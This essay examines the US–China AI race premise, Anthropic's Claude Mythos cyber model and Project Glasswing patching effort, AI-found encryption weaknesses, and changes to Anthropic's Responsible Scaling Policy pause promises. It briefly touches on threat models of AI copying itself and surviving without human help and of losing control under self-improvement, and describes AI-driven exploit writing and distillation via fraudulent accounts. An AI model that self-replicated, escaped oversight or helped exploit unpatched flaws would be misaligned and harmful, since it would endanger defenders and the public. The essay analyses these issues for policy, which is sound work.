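American officials fear China, much as OpenAI's founders feared Google. On 8 September 2026, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, someone asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the country could compete with China when so many towns objected to data centres. Bessent answered that America had to win, because if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", including a $1.5 trillion defence budget. According to 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the event, he also gave the AI companies a D minus for their dealings with local communities and blamed some of the protests on Chinese agitation.

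Asked about unpopular buildings, Bessent said America could not pause because the Chinese would not. The premise of a race let him answer the question as a matter of national survival.

The premise is also official policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House declared that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects similar statements. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When he ordered AI into a range of military systems, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Lobbyists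 have used the same argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Bessent doesn't always treat China's behaviour as fixed. In May 2026 he said that Beijing would discuss guardrails only because America was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November he described a new dialogue in which the two governments would compare ways of testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out, so it can't show how China would respond if America slowed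 down.

### What China says and does

China's State Council, or cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly concerns using AI in factories, laboratories and public services, and calls for take-up of AI agents and devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027. A government could pursue all of this without trying to build superintelligence. But Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China could push harder for human-level AI and the computing power it would need.

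Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Alibaba has its roadmap to superintelligence, and in July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks. Within three days, demand left Moonshot short of computing capacity, and it stopped taking subscriptions. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that the company might still give the model's weights away because other organisations could then run it on their own machines, and Kimi could spread much further than Moonshot's chips would allow. This is an ordinary commercial motive, and it wouldn't disappear if American companies stopped competing.

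There has also been some restraint in China. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, citing safety. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese lab had publicly given this reason for a delay before. Delaying a release is a much smaller step than pausing development, but Z.ai took it without waiting for an international agreement.

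This evidence shows that China is racing now. Bessent's argument depends on the claim that China would keep racing if the United States stopped, which the evidence does not show.

### How American AI speeds up China's

American companies help create the danger they cite from China only to the extent that China's pace depends on America's. If Chinese labs would advance just as fast without American rivals, American companies didn't create this danger and can't reduce it by stopping. If Chinese labs would advance only half as fast, American companies are producing a large part of it.

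American actions can speed up China's AI development by causing alarm there. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, calls these events "dual shocks". Chinese commentators asked why the breakthroughs weren't happening in China, five years after the government had announced its AI plan, and Chinese labs rushed to build their own language models.

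China's ambitions are therefore older than ChatGPT, though a foreign advance helped prompt even the 2017 plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has described the victories of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's London lab DeepMind, as China's "Sputnik moment".

American developers also fear Chinese progress. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Kimi K3 appeared ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign that an American lead could shrink quickly. That same month Anthropic was already calling for tighter export controls to extend the lead, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Arbel and Tokson see a security dilemma here, in which each country's defensive measures look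 like threats to the other, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe.

Export controls are harder to classify because they slow China down but also give it a reason to hurry. They slow it substantially. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Ho reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

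Chip controls are a way for the United States to stay ahead without anyone building a more dangerous model. It could keep them during a pause, and they would make the pause safer. But if the United States offered to pause while still trying to keep China behind, China might reasonably doubt that the offer was meant to help both sides.

The most direct influence is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On the day of Bessent's remark, the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models.

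China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. American companies including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI were among the 235 that signed a July 2026 open letter also defending distillation as a legitimate way to improve models. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*.

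Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic gave a figure. Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can let a developer use several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Part of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8 per cent, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent.

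Developers can also learn from a rival without using its model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but other labs now knew that the approach was effective. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

American officials seem not to have noticed that the two complaints of 8 September are in tension. The more Chinese labs rely on copying American models, the less they could achieve without them, and the weaker the claim that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down.

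### How far behind China is

Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with the first public, closed model to match its score of 337 on a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that score 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because a month had passed, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi.

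Other estimates are mostly longer. Those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* come from a research group that tracks AI progress. Two of its researchers, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, looked only at hacking skills, as did the UK government's AI Security Institute in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

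| Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model and the closed frontier | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | The same, for hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | The same, for hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | All Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |

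The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't train for. But Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model outscored every American model but one on a different index when it went on sale in October. All these comparisons exclude models that labs have built but not released.

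A three-month gap also doesn't mean that China will catch up in three months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is known, from how long the follower will take to reach the leader, which has to be forecast. With a tenth of the computing power, catching up could take considerably longer than three months.

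### Critics of the race narrative

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could do harm whether or not anyone was seriously racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the story of a US–China race to superintelligence.

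Arbel and Tokson criticize the race metaphor. A race has a finish line, as the space race did with the Moon landing, but they see no such point in AI. One country may get ahead for a while, and then the other catches up. To win for good, a country would have to use its temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson say American officials should tell the public if that is what they mean by winning.

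They also argue that moving faster may not increase the American lead. OpenAI overtook Google with the transformer, which Google's researchers had published. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up war rooms to work out what DeepSeek had done. Spies could spread methods even faster. If methods spread this easily, each country's advances bring forward the rival system it fears.

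The critics' argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. If a small lead lets a country's AI improve itself first, the lead could grow instead of fading, and the race would have something like a finish line after all. Arbel and Tokson reply that this requires exponential returns, while technologies usually give diminishing ones, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. This was a reasonable bet when they wrote in May 2026, but it looks less safe since September, when OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", as Axios reported. But if self-improvement does take off, developers will also have the least time to notice that a system isn't doing what was intended, so a country could win the race and still lose control of its AI.

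Their most important argument is that belief in a race may be a "hyperstition", their term for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. This is the bad outcome of the assurance game, where the players are governments and they take each new round of investment as proof that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson add that the race gives labs "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

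### What China could do with an American pause

A defender of speed can accept that America provokes China and still oppose a pause. China has its own reasons to want economic growth and military strength, and its companies want customers. Fear of America may have made them start sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily stop if that fear went away. An American pause would make it easier for them to catch up, and the critics' own point that knowledge leaks suggests they would do so quickly.

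How much this matters depends on how much of China's pace is independent of what American labs do. Suppose Chinese labs are three months behind when every American lab stops for a year. If the Chinese labs move at the pace the Americans had been keeping, they catch up after three months and finish the year nine months ahead.

Now suppose that half of their pace comes from following the Americans. They may still draw level in three months, because the American models they are learning from already exist. After that there is nobody left to copy, so they continue at half speed and finish four and a half months ahead. If only a fifth of their pace is their own, they finish less than two months ahead. (Only the three-month gap comes from a measurement, and drawing level would probably take longer.)

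Ho's analysis supports this way of dividing up the year. Copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up, and it can pass the leader only by making its own discoveries. Bessent fears that China will pull ahead, which it can't do by copying. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China as freeriding, and a free rider has trouble advancing when the leader stops.

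The example supports part of each side's argument. America would lose its lead in a long unilateral pause even if China depended heavily on American research, so Bessent has a point. But America would stay ahead if the pause were shorter than its lead, and stopping may remove a large part of the danger. China might also slow down once America had, and would then finish less far ahead, or not ahead at all. The example leaves this out because nobody knows how likely it is.

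### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have twice rushed to build terrible weapons because they wrongly believed a dictatorship was about to get them first. Belfield (2022) describes both cases in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before becoming a whistleblower.

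The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what people would do with it. But German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard came to believe that Hitler might get a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging an American programme. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output.

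By June 1942, Germany had decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other things. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning late in 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist on the project to do so, and the Americans carried on. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme either. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with much help from spies inside the project. America had in effect supplied its next rival with the design, and American AI labs worry about doing something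 similar.

Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, though this is a guess about what would have happened without it. He also accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The many who stayed after their stated reason for joining no longer applied are harder to defend.

The second mistake began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, prepared for President Eisenhower, warned of a coming "missile gap". The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg, then in his twenties, worked seventy-hour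 weeks on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He didn't expect to live long enough to collect a pension, so he didn't join RAND's pension scheme.

By Ellsberg's account, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviets had four such missiles. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

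The United States didn't slow down after learning this. It went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, let the Soviets know in a speech that America had seen through the bluff. Nine days later they set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. Belfield calls the explosion a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test several days before Gilpatric spoke.

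The longer-term Soviet response is clearer. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. The Soviets then began building intercontinental missiles in earnest, and by the early 1970s they had more than the United States, so the gap Americans had imagined in 1957 had become real. The American build-up gave the Soviets a strong reason to do this, though not the only one, since they had also had to back down over Cuba.

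Belfield chose these cases as cautionary tales, so they don't show that countries usually overestimate their rivals. He mentions that American intelligence also underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. In the mid-1950s, however, it credited them with hundreds of long-range bombers when they had a few dozen.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect. Americans couldn't count Soviet missiles until they had satellites over Soviet territory, but China's AI industry is clearly real, and anyone with enough computers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. Americans don't know what China would do if the United States stopped, and they can't learn that from satellite images. Leading in AI may also bring an advantage that leading in missiles never did, because AI can help design its successors.

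Belfield's essay contains a closer parallel, and it favours Bessent. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviets thought America was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat. So they broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, to keep up with an American programme that no longer existed. The treaty had no inspections that could have shown them their mistake.

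## Claude Mythos and the rush to repair software

When Anthropic told software makers in April 2026 to hurry to repair their code, it could show them real flaws, which it had found with its new model, Claude Mythos. In the 1950s, by contrast, Americans hurried to match Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist.

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Its staff had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

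Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

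In the announcement, Anthropic asked defenders to "act now" because similar abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. It also wrote that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI and that governments should help. The first request would be good advice even if Anthropic closed, but the second is a reason to keep racing and depends on the premise that AI development is a race.

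### From finding flaws to fixing them

Six weeks later, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding them was no longer the hard part. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers, and there the repairs lagged far behind:

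| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious by those checks | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last figure is low partly because maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw, and most of that time remained. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with one of Anthropic's public models.

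A patch doesn't protect people until they install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch first, and that many fixes require them to shut systems down for a while. Most attacks use flaws that already have a fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers by drawing attention to the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that researchers using GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Finding flaws faster can therefore leave people less safe for a time if they can't install the fixes as quickly.

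In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards may well have been ready by then, but Anthropic had added roughly 150 organisations to Glasswing only a week before the release (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

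### How large the jump was

Some people suspected a sales pitch. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The UK's AI Security Institute did evaluate it and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered critics who thought his video about the model too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50" on whether they were right.

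The most careful review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. To measure exploitation, the researchers combined about 15 benchmarks. They estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

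The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

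Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, but the evidence firmly supports only one, writing exploits, which is the skill attackers need most. Defenders benefit too, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype, and that people would have to patch software much faster if such abilities became widely available.

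### Whether rivals would have built it anyway

Anthropic didn't put the flaws in the software, and most of them would have been there if the company had never existed. But a flaw that only a handful of experts could find and use did little harm while those experts were busy or honest. Anthropic increased the danger by making such flaws easier to find and use.

Someone else would probably have done so within months. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps it has measured, and OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made the same month. By early September, OpenAI was describing its Astra model as having reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Criminals weren't waiting for Mythos either. In May, Google confirmed that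 a criminal had used a frontier model to find and exploit a flaw nobody else knew about, according to The Next Web.

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, somebody would have matched its skill at exploiting flaws by about November 2026 had the trend continued. That is good evidence that rivals were close behind, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without Anthropic, because Anthropic's earlier models helped set the trend. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* singles out one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, as a notable jump in February.

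Anthropic may have brought this danger forward by some months, and then spent some of those months helping people prepare for it. Defenders would have been worse off if the first company to build such a model had simply put it on sale. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but how much depends on how much software people managed to repair.

### How long defenders have

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can watch how people use a closed model, block some requests and withdraw it, but can do none of this once it publishes the weights. Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was six to seven months for hacking skills. Counting from 7 April, a model matching Mythos Preview would become available to download some time between early October and early November. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would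 make a similarly large jump, so the real date may have been later.

Anthropic's figures from May suggest that this was too short. The company expected nearly 3,900 of the open-source flaws it had already found to prove serious. Even if it had sent all 530 of its reports in the 45 days since the announcement, it would have needed more than nine months at that pace just to report the rest. Maintainers would then have had to write the patches and users to install them. (Anthropic may have sped up later, and it also hoped to keep finding more flaws, which would lengthen the queue.)

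Each advance gives defenders a new deadline before the last one has passed. If developers release a much better model every three months and open-weight models trail by six and a half, defenders face deadlines in months 6.5, 9.5 and 12.5, and are always working towards at least two at once. Lyptus Research estimates, according to The Decoder, that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also put the open-weight lag at 5.7 months. By these estimates, when open-weight models match the hacking skills of today's best closed model, the best closed model at that point will be able to complete tasks about twice as long.

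Repairs carry over from one period to the next, so how long the emergency lasts depends largely on whether each new model exposes flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6, though some of the increase may reflect greater effort. The result from curl, by contrast, suggests that well-checked code can run short of flaws. The emergency will fade by itself if most important software becomes like curl. Otherwise, the companies that decide when to release a better model are also setting deadlines for every hospital and water company that has to patch.

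### What remains after the developer stops

Deleting Mythos Preview would do little for anyone's safety, because Anthropic's rivals have similar models, people have copies of weaker ones that nobody can take back, and criminals know that the approach works. Like carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, this danger persists after its producers stop, but people can reduce it fairly quickly by repairing software.

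Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues from this that governments should worry less about restricting models and prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older American models. He wasn't especially skilled, and left his own CV on a computer he used for the attacks. Uren thinks a downloadable model could now help someone do the same.

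That argument is persuasive for abilities that already exist, but much less so for the next model, which nobody can download because it hasn't been built. If Anthropic alone had stopped in April, nearly all of the danger would have remained, and OpenAI would have kept starting new periods of preparation for defenders. If every frontier developer had stopped, the existing danger would have remained, but defenders would have had only one more deadline to meet.

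### Weaknesses in encryption

The same problem soon arose with encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers private. In July Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two weaknesses that didn't affect any system in use. More serious findings followed, which AI companies took to the US government privately. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had not broken the encryption in use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

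On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Officials added the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged anyway, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Reuters reported that Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google had almost entirely stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied.

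Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", don't affect the main post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were moving up their own switch to the new standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. They didn't mention a pause, but cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

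Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose without slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so fewer honest attempts would mean less reason to trust ciphers. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept within one country or a few laboratories. Fortune disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. The standards are already changing, which helps her case. A cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at testing ciphers.

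Her second point is a version of the race premise, and it is stronger here than usual. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models would find them too. But two leading companies finding them at about the same time doesn't show that a laboratory half a year behind would find them just as soon. Slowing the research might only delay an adversary, especially one that hoped to steal the results, as VandeHei reports intelligence officials fear. But a delay of seven months would still give Anthropic and OpenAI enough time to finish their own migration.

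The reported pause also makes Bessent's claim that America cannot stop because China won't hard to defend for at least one kind of dangerous work. If Reuters is right, three competing American companies stopped the same line of research at their government's request, without any promise from Beijing. That research was a small part of their business, and nobody has reported what Chinese laboratories did in response, so it is a long way from a pause on frontier AI.

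### Heeding the warning and questioning its author

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the signatories expected more and more complicated attacks as companies "continue to build" models capable of carrying them out. Some of those companies had signed the letter, so they were describing their own conduct in the third person. Cohen's academics did the same when they said that academics would go abroad. If OpenAI and Anthropic had written "we" instead, they would have been telling hospitals to hurry because they were going to keep building such models, and a hospital could fairly ask them why.

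A hospital should install the patches first, even if it is right to resent the warning. The flaws are real regardless of who reports them, and attackers can still exploit them. The same reasoning applies to replacing old encryption.

A separate question is what Anthropic owes the people who must now hurry. It withheld its model for nine weeks and gave some defenders a head start, which is more than the law required. But most of its $104 million in support was credit for using its own product. The $4 million in donations comes to about $1,000 for each serious open-source flaw it expected to confirm, and people still have to check and patch each flaw and install the fix. Maintainers who asked for slower reports needed time more than credits. Anthropic could give them a little time by spacing out its reports, and perhaps much more by delaying its next advance in hacking skill, if OpenAI did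 the same.

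## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training more powerful models whenever its ability to build them got ahead of the safeguards they required. The commitment did not depend on what OpenAI or anyone else did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone could leave the world less safe. In June it wrote that it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

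Anthropic modelled the 2023 policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter protections at each higher level. It put its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk that someone would misuse it to kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

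Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective computing power (which also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before the model was dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the danger was real, it wouldn't resume until the protections were in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

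In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI, because other companies' dangerous models didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to build one too. It feared that doing otherwise would lead to "a race to the bottom". This policy ruled out the excuse of Glover's chemical weapons scientist, who says that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

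### How the exceptions grew

The 2023 policy had one exception based on what others did. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help avert it. Anthropic would consult governments first.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate.

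Few people seem to have noticed this clause in a footnote. On its first page, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Writing in a personal capacity, Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give legislators something to copy.

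The first of these worked to some extent. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 protections, including filters that block dangerous requests. It didn't have to pause, because the protections were ready. Karnofsky thinks the filters would have been much weaker without the policy.

The next level looked far harder. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders thought they might reach it within two years, and that it would probably require them to protect their models from theft by powerful states. He saw no way to do that in time without a pause, possibly one lasting years. He also noticed that the prospect of a pause created enormous pressure inside the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but such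 pressure is a weakness in a promise enforced by whoever made it. Anthropic could also have dealt with it by letting an outside body judge the models' abilities.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, it thought that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, every frontier developer should have to show that even teams backed by powerful states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and public reports on risk. It did not lower any protections already in place.

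An appendix sets out what Anthropic would do in response to competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that its own risk is contained | Delay as needed until it is at least as safe as they are |
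| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" meant able to fit two years of AI progress into one, so Claude Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, however long, wouldn't have triggered the first promise.

The table leaves out the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one can't show that its models are safe. Anthropic did not promise to delay in that case. If every company adopted the same appendix and none could make a strong case for safety, none would have to stop. They would be in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game, each waiting for evidence about the others.

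Anthropic also said that when AI was dangerous across the industry, it might justify going ahead by making a "marginal risk" argument, that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable presupposes the race premise that other developers will go ahead whatever Anthropic does.

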